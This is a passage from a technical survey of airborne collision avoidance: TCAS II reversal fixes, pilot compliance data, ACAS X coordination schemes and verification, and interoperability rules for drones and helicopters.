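In most of the 23 encounters that went wrong with both pilots responding, an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute received an advisory in the opposite direction. A pilot told to descend needs about 15 seconds to stop such a climb with the standard response. Because the unit's estimate of vertical speed lags behind the real one, the unit can treat a complying pilot as noncompliant and issue an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski judged this undesirable but not alarming, because 21 of the 23 encounters also involved a rare combination of equipment.

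One part of CP112E was meant to suppress harmful reversals between two compliant pilots, a problem that had appeared only in simulations. Lincoln Laboratory found that this part made other encounters between compliant pilots worse, so the designers dropped it rather than delay the rest of CP112E.

The choice therefore depended on how many pilots complied, and monitoring data showed that many did not. Kuchar and Drumm describe radar recordings around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, which covered roughly 200,000 flight hours and 1,725 advisories. Only 13 percent of responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 63 percent, the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in 24 percent the pilot went the wrong way.

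Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to climb. That may have been safe in that encounter, but the same decision can lead to both aircraft descending together. Whatever the reason, compliance was far below 99 percent.

### Version 7.1 and "level off"

RTCA approved the standard for Version 7.1 in June 2008. It included CP112E and a second European proposal, which replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". The designers of the second proposal hoped it would stop pilots from responding in the wrong direction.

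The clearer instruction to level off also helps the reversal logic. Under an old limit such as "do not descend faster than 2,000 feet per minute", a pilot can descend quite fast and still comply, so CP112E did not try to detect disobedience to these limits. Disobedience is easier to recognise when the instruction is to level off. In Chludzinski's analysis of encounters where one pilot ignored the advisory or the other aircraft had no TCAS, the new instruction prevented 60 near mid-air collisions and caused 17.

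Europe did not make Version 7.1 compulsory until 1 December 2015, more than 15 years after its own analysts had described the flaw. EUROCONTROL says the rule covers civil fixed-wing aircraft with turbine engines that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or have more than 19 passenger seats. In the United States, the FAA expected the first units by 2010 or 2011 but expected older versions to stay in use where authorised. A mixture of versions brings only part of the benefit. When one pilot did not respond in Lincoln Laboratory's European model, a pair of aircraft with one old and one new unit had a risk ratio of 21.7 percent, about halfway between the results for two old units and two new ones.

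### Compliance since the change

The most detailed recent figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection and serviceability*, a EUROCONTROL study of 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours, and the analysts assumed that every aircraft had Version 7.1. They checked each aircraft's vertical speed 8 and 12 seconds after its first advisory:

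| Response to first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, too weak | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% |

The eight-second check is slightly too strict, because even the standard response takes 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute from level flight. The study therefore also used a more lenient method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. Pilots still failed to follow 45 percent of advisories correctly by that measure, according to *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* puts the failure rate at more than 40 percent and recommends the company's automatic functions as a remedy.

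Delay explains some of the errors. About 42 percent of responses to "level off" were in the wrong direction after eight seconds, but only 19 percent after twelve. Many of the pilots going the wrong way at eight seconds were probably still slowing an existing climb or descent. Nineteen percent is still high for an instruction worded to prevent this mistake.

Pilots followed climb advisories correctly in 22 percent of cases after eight seconds and 21 percent after twelve, so extra time did not help. Seeing the other aircraft does not seem to explain the failures either. Pilots should be able to see it more easily at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, yet above 29,000 feet they followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories correctly at the eight-second check. Most of the other responses above that altitude were too weak rather than in the wrong direction.

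Michalski and Drozdowski found only five reversals among the second advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Two pilots responded correctly, one overshot, one responded too weakly and one went the wrong way. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but a reversal does rely on pilots to follow a new instruction when at least one of them may already have ignored the first.

At the rate estimated from the two events in 2001 and 2002, nine million flight hours would have included about 42 encounters that needed a reversal. The radar study left out brief advisories, and an encounter that needs a reversal does not always get one, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. But the difference suggests either that such encounters have become less common since pilots received clearer orders to give the advisory priority, or that the original estimate was too high.

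## Forced and implicit coordination compared in ACAS X simulations

The reversal repair added rules to TCAS II, which already had many. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), changing any TCAS II rule can have effects on collision risk and the alert rate that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. ACAS X, the successor family, replaces most of the rules with a table of costs. Its designers assign a cost to each outcome, and a computer calculates in advance which advisory has the lowest expected cost in each situation.

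Two ACAS X units with identical tables can still send both aircraft the same way, because the table does not specify which one should climb. In 2013, Asmar used more than a million simulated encounters to test several ways to prevent this. The main alternatives were forced cooperation, in which one unit announces its choice and the other is limited to compatible ones, and implicit coordination, in which both units compute the same pair of actions for the two aircraft without announcing anything.

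### How the cost table works

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the present state and action.

In Asmar's version, the state has five parts: the difference in altitude (31 possible values), the vertical speed of each aircraft (25 values each), the seconds left before a potential near mid-air collision (41), and the state of the current advisory, including whether the pilot has started to respond (19). This gives about 15.1 million states. The model represents horizontal movement only through the time remaining.

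The computer starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards one second at a time, using the same formula for every state:

Cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average, over the possible next states, of the lowest cost available in each

Each next state counts toward the average in proportion to its probability. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the whole computation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

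In Asmar's version, a near mid-air collision costs 0.65, a reversal 0.008 and a typical alert 0.0023. Suppose an alert would cut the probability of a near mid-air collision from 2 percent to 1 percent. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.65, or 0.013, while alerting costs 0.01 × 0.65 + 0.0023, or 0.0088, so the unit alerts. If the alert would cut the probability only from 0.7 to 0.5 percent, silence costs 0.0046 and alerting 0.0056, so the unit waits. (Both sums leave out some smaller charges.)

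Under these probabilities, a pilot who has just received a first advisory has a one in six chance of starting to respond each second, so the average delay is five seconds. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, as if it had no collision avoidance system.

When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, the table delays the alert, a result that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting to see which aircraft ends up higher can be better than committing to a direction that the unit must later reverse. Random drift may move one aircraft above the other before the units have to choose directions.

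In flight, sensor readings don't determine the state exactly, so the unit averages the table's costs over the states that the readings make likely. It then adds costs for factors the table leaves out, such as 0.05 for any reversal within 10 seconds of an advisory. The unit can coordinate in the same way, by adding an infinite cost to every advisory that the other aircraft has ruled out.

### Why the designers did not solve for both aircraft together

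A more direct approach would be to compute the best pair of policies for the two aircraft. Asmar considered a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process the appropriate model, in which several agents share one goal but each acts on its own observations. Computing the policies is difficult because one aircraft's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on readings the first cannot see.

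The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. Suppose each aircraft gets one of two readings every second and chooses between two actions. Its policy must specify an action for every sequence of readings it might have had before each decision. Over five decisions there are 31 such sequences, so each aircraft has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion, and the pair has more than four billion billion combinations. With ten decisions, the number of policies for one aircraft has 308 digits.

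Better methods do not have to try every combination, but the general problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve all cases in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Even finding a solution within a guaranteed distance of the best one is that hard. These worst-case results do not prove that collision avoidance in particular is intractable. But with 15 million states for a single decision-maker, Asmar judged both exact and approximate solutions intractable.

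The model becomes much easier if both aircraft can see everything, because one planner can then choose both actions. This would require the units to exchange all their observations instantly, but the TCAS link carries little more than "do not pass above" or "do not pass below". Earlier ACAS X research tried the easier model, but according to Asmar, it brought little benefit and performed worse than simple forced cooperation.

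### Improving forced cooperation

Asmar generated 1.33 million encounters from a statistical model of American radar data. Each geometry appeared twice, with the two flight paths swapped, so the aircraft with the lower transponder address had no systematic advantage. Pilots responded to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three.

The table gives each scheme's risk ratio and the part due to induced near mid-air collisions, which would not have happened if neither aircraft had carried a system.

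| Coordination | Risk ratio | Induced part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0533 | 0.0313 |
| Basic forced cooperation | 0.0066 | 0.0046 |
| With three improvements | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |
| With all four improvements | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| TCAS II on both aircraft | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

Without coordination, the collision avoidance units caused more than half of the remaining near mid-air collisions. Basic forced cooperation cut the total risk to an eighth. Under this scheme, the yielding aircraft obeys every prohibition from the priority aircraft, which ignores all messages from the yielding aircraft.

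But the basic scheme performed much worse than TCAS II despite the optimised table, probably partly because it lacked TCAS II's exception for a yielding aircraft that alerts first. Asmar's first improvement added this exception, so the priority aircraft's first advisory had to be compatible with the one already issued.

The second improvement extended this idea beyond the first advisory. A message from the yielding aircraft penalized the priority aircraft's incompatible advisories without forbidding them. This reduces reversals but makes the priority aircraft slower to react if the other pilot does not comply.

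The third concerned ties. When the yielding aircraft has to abandon a climb, the action with the next lowest cost in its table may be to issue no advisory. The crew would then hear that the conflict was over and, shortly afterwards, an order to descend. Asmar added a large cost to ending the advisory here, so that the unit would go straight from "climb" to "descend".

These three changes together cut the risk ratio from 0.0066 to 0.0029. Asmar tested them only as a group, so their separate contributions are unknown.

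The fourth change was a temporary penalty, which Asmar added for changing an advisory after a message arrived. Because the table assumes that the other aircraft moves at random, a unit could otherwise change its advisory before the other pilot had time to respond, particularly when the aircraft were at similar heights. To avoid waiting for a pilot who was going the wrong way, the unit recorded the other aircraft's vertical speed when the message arrived and dropped the penalty if that aircraft then manoeuvred in the same direction as the unit's own advisory. This lowered the risk ratio to 0.0019 and made ACAS X safer than TCAS II, which the first three changes had not done.

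Even then, ACAS X induced nearly twice as many near mid-air collisions as TCAS II. Its advantage came from resolving more of the conflicts that already existed, and it alerted in 22 percent of encounters, compared with 50 percent for TCAS II. Asmar noted that the aviation community regards induced near mid-air collisions as worse than unresolved ones, and recommended more work on the induced ones.

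Asmar also tried building cooperation into the table in advance by adding a variable for the message received. In principle this is better, because the costs then reflect that a prohibition will also restrict later choices. But the full version made the table five times as large and lowered the risk ratio only from 0.00185 to 0.00183. He recommended adding the costs in flight instead.

### Computing the other aircraft's answer

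Implicit coordination would remove the need for messages about advisories. ACAS X does not achieve it automatically, because each unit's table assumes that the pilot of its own aircraft responds to advisories while the other aircraft moves at random. The same direction can therefore be rated best for both aircraft in an encounter.

Asmar solved this by having both units look up the same table entry. The priority aircraft uses the table as usual. The yielding aircraft looks up the encounter from the priority aircraft's side, finds the best-scoring advisory and does the opposite. Suppose the yielding aircraft is level, 200 feet above a priority aircraft that is climbing at 500 feet per minute. The yielding aircraft looks up the entry for an aircraft climbing at 500 feet per minute towards level traffic 200 feet above. If the best-scoring advisory there is "descend", the yielding aircraft climbs.

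The aircraft still need their transponder addresses to determine which one takes the opposite advisory. Every advisory must also have an exact opposite, so Asmar removed those that tell a pilot to maintain the current climb or descent. The results below use this smaller set, so forced cooperation does slightly worse than before.

| Coordination | Perfect data | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0563 | 0.0548 |
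| Implicit | 0.0086 | 0.0348 |
| Implicit and forced together | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
| Forced | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

The implicit scheme reduced the risk by a factor of 6.5 with perfect data, but by only about a third with realistic sensors. The simulated sensors had typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing, and each unit received the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 feet.

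Such small errors can defeat the scheme even when both aircraft apply the same rule correctly. In the earlier example of two aircraft six feet apart, the priority aircraft is at 30,004 feet and the yielding one is at 30,010, but each transmits 30,000. Suppose the shared table always sends the higher aircraft up. The priority aircraft calculates that it is four feet higher and climbs. The yielding aircraft calculates that the priority aircraft is ten feet lower and will therefore descend, so it climbs as well.

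Forced cooperation is less sensitive to these errors because the yielding aircraft does not have to infer what the priority aircraft has chosen. Noise raised the risk ratio by 29 percent under forced cooperation and quadrupled it under the implicit scheme. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the developers of TCAS had already concluded that the units needed to exchange explicit messages.

Noise explains only part of the implicit scheme's poor results. Even with perfect data, its risk was more than four times that of forced cooperation, and combining the two did worse than forced cooperation alone. Asmar thought this was probably because the yielding aircraft used costs calculated for the other aircraft's situation. Its advisory was compatible, but not necessarily good for its own pilot. A table with the same costs from both sides would not have this fault, so the experiment is stronger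 evidence against this simple scheme than against implicit coordination in general. The sensitivity to noise would be harder to remove, because any implicit scheme needs both units to reach the same answer from separate measurements.

### Assuming that the other aircraft will cooperate

Asmar's third approach was to compute a new table for aircraft expected to meet other equipped aircraft. The model replaced the randomly moving aircraft with one that followed the original ACAS X table. The computer found the best response to that aircraft, then the best response to an aircraft using the new table, and so on for seven rounds. Forced cooperation still prevented incompatible advisories.

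Keeping track of the other aircraft's advisory would have made the table much larger, so Asmar assumed instead that the other pilot responded at once but accelerated at only an eighth of the normal rate, to make up for the missing delay. He also raised the penalty for a near mid-air collision to offset the new table's tendency to wait too long.

| Other aircraft | Original table | New table |
|---|---|---|
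| Equipped with the same system | 0.00185 | 0.00173 |
| No system, altitude in 25-foot steps | 0.0150 | 0.0162 |
| No system, altitude in 100-foot steps | 0.0208 | 0.0260 |

The new table was 6.5 percent safer when both aircraft had it, but 8 percent less safe against the first kind of unequipped aircraft and 25 percent less safe against the second. The losses were also much larger in absolute terms. If all encounters were equally dangerous without a collision avoidance system, the gain would disappear once about one encounter in 11 involved an unequipped aircraft of the first kind, or one in 44 of the second.

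The original table is based on the assumption that the other aircraft moves at random, even when that aircraft has just announced a descent. This assumption provides a safety margin against aircraft that cannot cooperate and pilots who do not.

### When one pilot does not respond

Asmar repeated the encounters with one pilot ignoring every advisory, or responding two seconds late:

| Pilot behaviour | TCAS II | ACAS X | ACAS X with the new table |
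|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
| Priority pilot is late | 0.0057 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 |
| Yielding pilot is late | 0.0053 | 0.0047 | 0.0060 |
| Priority pilot does not respond | 0.0576 | 0.0267 | 0.0296 |
| Yielding pilot does not respond | 0.0398 | 0.0219 | 0.0242 |

ACAS X with the original table was the safest in every case except when both pilots responded normally. If the priority pilot did not respond, the risk with ACAS X was less than half that with TCAS II. But one unresponsive pilot made ACAS X 12 to 14 times as dangerous as with two responsive ones. Two extra seconds of delay by one pilot increased the risk with ACAS X about two and a half times, far more than the difference between ACAS X and TCAS II.

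The worst case for both systems is an unresponsive pilot in the priority aircraft. The other pilot is then the only one manoeuvring, but must obey a prohibition from an aircraft that is not following its own half of the plan. ICAO's 2022 standard keeps most of this restriction. In ACAS X, the yielding aircraft may start a reversal for lack of separation only before it receives a prohibition or after the other unit cancels that prohibition. The priority aircraft may do so at any time, but each unit may make only one such reversal per threat.

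Aircraft with ACAS X will also encounter aircraft with TCAS II for many years. When the TCAS II aircraft had priority, Asmar found a risk ratio of 0.0021, between the ratios for two ACAS X units and two TCAS II units. When the ACAS X aircraft had priority, the ratio was 0.0026, about the same as for two TCAS II units. An airline that upgrades may therefore gain little protection in these encounters until others upgrade too, although its crews will get fewer alerts immediately.

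### Combining the costs of two intruders

The table covers one other aircraft at a time. If there are two, ACAS X looks up the costs for each and has to combine them. Asmar gives this invented example:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for first intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Descending is the best action against the first intruder alone, and climbing is the best against the second alone. Adding the costs for the two intruders selects the climb, because its low cost against the second intruder makes up for its high cost against the first. Judging each action by the higher of its two costs selects the descent, whose higher cost is 8, compared with 11 for the climb.

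ACAS X uses the maximum, which suits a problem in which a single collision is a disaster, however safely the aircraft passes everyone else. Adding also counts the alerting penalty once for each intruder, although the pilot hears only one alert. This can delay the alert when the pilot most needs time.

Asmar also proved that neither method alerts if the unit would not alert for any of the intruders separately. This is a weakness, because a pilot may need extra time to pass above or below a whole group. A distant aircraft that posed no threat could also affect the choice, so he made the unit combine costs only for intruders that would cause an alert by themselves.

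After that change, adding the costs worked about as well as taking their maximum. In simulations with three ACAS X aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.0823 with the sum and 0.0822 with the maximum, compared with 0.0892 for three TCAS II aircraft. All three ratios are far higher than those for two aircraft, so adding a third aircraft affects the risk ratio much more than the method of combining costs does.

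Like TCAS II, ACAS X can tell a pilot to level off between conflicting threats, which relies on the other aircraft moving out of the way. Asmar found that an aircraft without a collision avoidance system often flew straight on into the one that had levelled off, so he blocked the level-off advisory when an unequipped aircraft was close in height and not moving away fast enough.

### Proofs and searches for failures

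Simulations of typical encounters can miss rare failures, which a mathematical proof could in principle rule out. But *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) estimates that checking the core table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. It instead proves statements about "safe regions", combinations of position and speed from which an aircraft can always avoid a near mid-air collision.

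Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the other aircraft flew at constant velocity. Cleaveland and colleagues modelled the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently and may, out of confusion, take the worst possible action. In their basic model, each advisory must meet the safe-region condition, and the pilot then chooses an acceleration without knowing what the other pilot will choose. A computer-checked proof shows that a pilot who starts in a safe region has a strategy that works against every permitted response.

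Inside such a region, the two aircraft's actions no longer need to be complementary, because the first pilot has a safe action whatever the other aircraft does. This holds only if the other aircraft keeps its vertical acceleration below a limit that the first can overcome, and turns only slightly or not at all. Without the acceleration limit, it could match every climb and descent, and two similar airliners at the same height would have no safe region. The proofs also assume that the first pilot follows the advisory with at least the standard acceleration. They apply to a mathematical model of the encounter, and do not show that the table always keeps an aircraft inside a safe region.

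In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead searched for failures. Their program controlled the random choices in a simulator, including how pilots flew without an advisory. It learned which choices led to a near mid-air collision and looked for the most probable of them. Both aircraft carried the same ACAS X prototype, the sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three.

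The program found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Each search began with aircraft likely to come close and then looked for movements that would defeat the system, so these numbers are not failure rates. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so a pilot who was above the other aircraft when the unit advised a climb was below it when the climb began. Other failures needed very fast turns or sudden vertical manoeuvres that pilots rarely make.

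The searches with three aircraft produced the most important finding for coordination. In some, every aircraft received one message not to climb and another not to descend, so all three levelled off and kept flying towards one another. This is the cycle described earlier with Red, Blue and Green. The developers already knew of the problem, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the program found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS II did. Some of the ACAS X failures came from its later alerts, which spare pilots many unnecessary advisories but leave less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Because the simulated sensors were perfect, none of these searches could reveal the disagreements that had made implicit coordination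 fail in Asmar's experiment.

### From prototype to standard

Katz and colleagues describe two flight-test campaigns with 279 scripted encounters, followed by nine months of flights in ordinary traffic across the United States. The later flights led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft. RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. ICAO's amendment allowing ACAS X has applied since 3 November 2022.

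The expected safety gain of ACAS X over TCAS II is smaller than early results suggested. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS II, a reduction of almost half. ICAO gives a reduction of about 20 percent for the standardised version. The two figures come from different simulations, and in the years between them the designers worked on balancing safety against unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues quote FAA results in which a late prototype issued 52 percent fewer alerts than TCAS II, compared with 40 percent fewer in 2012.

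TCAS II was still the mandated system when Katz and colleagues published their review in 2025, and they expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. The version of ACAS X for airliners therefore keeps TCAS II's coordination messages and address rule. Versions for uncrewed aircraft and helicopters can also advise turns, but turning in opposite directions is not always safe. Two aircraft meeting head-on, for example, should both turn right or both turn left.

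## Uncrewed aircraft among airliners: coordinating unlike systems

A drone may avoid an airliner by turning, while the airliner's TCAS II can only order a climb or a descent. A level turn by the drone cannot cancel the airliner's maneuver, but if the drone also climbs or descends while turning, its vertical movement could counteract the airliner's.

Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, gives the example of a drone climbing slowly near its maximum altitude. An airliner above it is descending, and TCAS II tells the crew to keep descending and pass below the drone. At about the same moment, the drone's software orders a turn. The drone is too close to its ceiling to keep climbing while it turns, so it starts to sink. Both aircraft are now descending, even though each instruction was sound.

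Suppose this happens at 15,000 feet, where TCAS II acts 30 seconds before closest approach and seeks 400 feet of vertical separation. The airliner is 150 feet above the drone and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the drone is climbing at 300. If the airliner changed to a climb, it would pass only about 345 feet above the drone, so the unit keeps it descending. The gap at closest approach then depends on what the drone does after the first five seconds:

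| Drone's vertical movement | Vertical gap |
|---|---|
| Keeps climbing at 300 feet per minute | 750 feet |
| Levels off | 625 feet |
| Descends at 500 feet per minute | about 420 feet |
| Descends at 1,500 feet per minute | 0 feet |

A reversal might still prevent a collision in the last case, but the unit would first have to detect the drone's descent, and the airliner's pilot would then need time to respond.

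### Londner's worst case

Londner, of Lincoln Laboratory, simulated several million encounters between a drone and an airliner. The airliner used either TCAS II or ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. The drone used the turning logic of ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. Five seconds after its first advisory to turn, the drone changed its vertical speed by a set amount, up to 1,500 feet per minute.

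He made this change as harmful as possible. He first simulated each encounter with a drone that received no guidance, to find out whether the airliner would pass above or below it, and then made the drone move towards the airliner's path. The drone also ignored the order to turn, so that order did nothing to separate the aircraft.

For comparison, Londner measured the risk ratio when the other aircraft carried only a transponder, which was 0.030 for TCAS II and 0.014 for ACAS Xa. Changes of up to 500 feet per minute in the drone's vertical speed did not raise the risk above these baselines, except that ACAS Xa exceeded its own baseline, but not that of TCAS II, when the drone could climb or descend at up to 1,500 feet per minute. Larger changes raised the risk for both systems, but more for TCAS II, and ACAS Xa was safer in every combination tested.

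Londner then added one-way coordination. When the airliner's unit issued an advisory, the drone had to obey the complementary prohibition, "do not climb" or "do not descend", even if this meant levelling off. The drone placed no restriction on the airliner. In the example above, "do not descend" would rule out the last two rows of the table. With this rule, the risk fell below the baselines for every vertical speed and every size of change.

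That result is partly due to Londner limiting the drone's vertical speed but not that of the transponder-only aircraft, which made some of the drone encounters easier to resolve from the start. Comparing the drone with and without coordination is fairer because it had the same limits in both cases. Coordination reduced the risk in all but one of these comparisons, and the exception was small enough to be due to chance.

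As with the controllers' orders over Japan and Überlingen, changes are most dangerous at about the time of the airliner's advisory. Much later changes matter less because the aircraft have already separated. With the largest changes, TCAS II issued its first advisory an average of 7.0 seconds after the drone's, but only 2.7 seconds after it in encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In the ACAS Xa encounters that ended that way, the airliner's advisory came 1.3 seconds before the drone's, partly because of a reversal fault in the prototype. A drone timed to avoid the dangerous moment for one system could therefore maneuver at the dangerous moment for the other.

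When Londner let the drone turn as instructed, the risk fell below the baselines without vertical coordination, except against TCAS II with the fastest drone and the largest change. The worst case therefore overstates the danger from a drone that obeys its own software, but regulators could use its figure of 500 feet per minute for how much vertical freedom a drone could keep without coordination.

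### A region without vertical guidance

Many drones carry a detect-and-avoid system, which replaces the pilot's view from the cockpit. Its purpose is to keep the drone "well clear" of other aircraft, which is a greater distance than TCAS II tries to achieve. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, give the American definition. A drone is no longer well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

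- The two aircraft are less than 450 feet apart vertically.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- They are less than 35 seconds from closest approach.

Such a system may suggest a descent to restore this distance just before the airliner's unit also orders a descent. If the drone can receive the airliner's prohibition, it can choose a compatible manoeuvre. Otherwise, it has to avoid conflicting with an advisory that it cannot detect and that may not have been issued yet.

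The American solution restricts the drone's vertical guidance within what the standard calls the collision avoidance region. There, a drone that has no prohibition from the airliner may not receive a suggested altitude, or a suggested vertical speed that differs from its current one by more than 500 feet per minute. It can still receive guidance to turn. Unlike forced cooperation, this rule removes nearly all the drone's vertical options before the airliner has chosen.

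The region begins when the aircraft are less than 50 seconds from closest approach and also meet at least one of two vertical conditions: they are less than 50 seconds from the same altitude, or they are now less than 800 feet apart vertically. The time to closest approach uses a modified formula, with distance in nautical miles and closing speed in knots:

Modified time = (distance² − 1.1²) ÷ (distance × closing speed) × 3,600

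The formula treats the time as zero once the aircraft are within 1.1 nautical miles of each other. At 2.54 nautical miles and 150 knots, dividing distance by speed gives 61 seconds, but the formula gives a modified time of 49.5 seconds. The thresholds are the largest that TCAS II uses at any altitude, with 15 seconds added to the time thresholds to allow for the pilot's response and the delay in tracking altitude.

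RTCA asked NASA to test its draft definition of the collision avoidance region. Thipphavong and colleagues compared it with two alternatives by simulating 1.3 million encounters with a drone flying level at 5,000 feet. The region had to begin before every TCAS II advisory, but too large a region would remove vertical guidance while the drone could still use it safely. The table includes one row from an earlier paper, Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues (2016), *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems*. "Predicted gap" means the vertical separation expected at closest approach.

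| | Draft: both vertical conditions, predicted gap | Either condition, predicted gap | Either condition, present gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II advisories issued before the region began | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| TCAS II advisories issued without the region ever beginning | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Regions that began before the drone's own warning | 0.1% | 23.8% | 3.2% |
| Drone warnings issued before the region began | 78.9% | 63.2% | 94.7% |
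| Regions with no TCAS II advisory at all | 65.5% | 69.1% | 71.2% |

The draft failed to protect nearly a quarter of TCAS II advisories. Its worst fault occurred when two aircraft flew level at the same altitude. Because neither was climbing or descending, the time to reach the same altitude was undefined, so the region never began, even if they were flying straight at each other.

The second and third definitions both covered every advisory, but the second used the predicted gap, which made the region begin too early. For example, an aircraft 2,033 feet above the drone and descending at 2,000 feet per minute could be on course to reach the drone's altitude at closest approach. The second definition would already restrict the drone, but the third would not restrict it until the two aircraft were closer. RTCA accepted the third definition in 2016.

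Under the accepted definition, the drone would still have lost vertical guidance without any TCAS II advisory in 71 percent of the simulated encounters that entered the region. The simulation gave rare geometries the same weight as common ones, so this is not the rate to expect in real traffic. One cause of these losses is that the 800-foot limit applies at every altitude, while TCAS II uses 600 feet below 20,000 feet. Thipphavong and colleagues suggested that further research test limits that vary with altitude.

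Accepting unnecessary restrictions to cover every advisory seems right, because the drone can still turn. At 100 knots and three degrees per second, a turn moves it about 3,200 feet to the side in 30 seconds, far more than it could climb or descend. But the simulations had no sensor errors, and neither aircraft manoeuvred. The zeros in the table therefore show that the definition covers the TCAS II rules, but they don't show that a real drone will always detect in time that it has entered the region.

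### What a new system must do

The restricted region applied to one kind of drone guidance and one kind of airliner system. RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards (MASPS) for the Interoperability of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), known as DO-382, set out more general rules. EUROCAE, the European body that writes avionics standards, had published its own edition, ED-264, under the same title three months earlier.

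The main aim is to keep new systems from degrading existing ones. Compliance does not prove that a system prevents collisions well or guarantee its approval. New systems must adapt to existing ones, which is sensible because tens of thousands of TCAS II units are already flying and few airlines would replace them to accommodate drones.

The standard classes systems as senior, junior or peer. As the names imply, a junior system yields to a senior one, and peers have equal standing. Several combinations are forbidden, and EUROCAE explains why:

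- A junior system must always be able to advise a turn or some other manoeuvre that is not vertical. This is presumably because the senior system's choice may leave it no useful climb or descent.
- A junior system must have a newer type of transponder, because an older one cannot announce that the system is junior, and the coordination rules would break down.
- A senior system that actively interrogates other aircraft may not be limited to turns. It has to be able to coordinate vertically with TCAS II.

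The last rule follows from the address tie-break. If the drone has the lower address, the airliner's TCAS II depends on the drone's system to start a reversal. A system that could only command turns could not do this, and the airliner's crew would be left with an advisory that no longer worked.

The standard still allows some weaker combinations, such as a new active system with an older transponder. If regulators permit this one, other aircraft cannot distinguish the system from TCAS II and may coordinate with it incorrectly. The standard includes a warning about this risk.

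It also provides for future passive systems, which would not interrogate other aircraft. They would rely mainly on ADS-B, the signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position, and would broadcast their prohibitions the same way. But even the newer transponders have no provision for broadcasting these prohibitions. If a passive system needs such a message from an ACAS Xu aircraft that cannot send one, it must not issue any advisory, whether to climb, descend or turn. This rule avoids two uncoordinated manoeuvres but leaves only the ACAS Xu aircraft with an active collision avoidance system. That is reasonable if the system works, but there is no backup if it fails.

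The rules also cover well-clear guidance that could interfere with another aircraft's collision avoidance system, but they do not cover interactions between two well-clear systems of different designs. So two drones from different manufacturers could both comply and still receive conflicting guidance while trying to keep their distance from each other.

### Versions for drones and helicopters

ACAS Xu combines well-clear guidance and collision avoidance for large drones, and can advise climbs, descents and turns. Its standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), covers flight between airports but does not meet the separate American requirements for the area around them. Most drones do not have to carry a collision avoidance system, and the European Union exempts uncrewed aircraft from its requirement to carry TCAS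 II Version 7.1.

ACAS sXu is a version of ACAS X for small drones. The 2020 interoperability standard gives no guidance for very small drones that stay close to the ground, although such a system might be useful for them.

ACAS Xr is for helicopters, with or without a pilot aboard. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes its first flight test, which NASA completed in October 2023 with the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the American military research agency DARPA. One helicopter carried ACAS Xr and flew 33 planned encounters with a second helicopter. The system could issue advisories to turn and to climb or descend at the same time. The pilots never overrode an advisory, although they found some sequences of several advisories unacceptable. In an earlier simulator study, pilots had overridden advisories fairly often, mainly because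 the ground was close or because the advisory was to level off when they thought the gap was too small.

The second helicopter broadcast its position but did not carry ACAS Xr and was not expected to avoid the first. The test therefore provides evidence about the advisories and the pilots' responses, but not about coordination between two systems.

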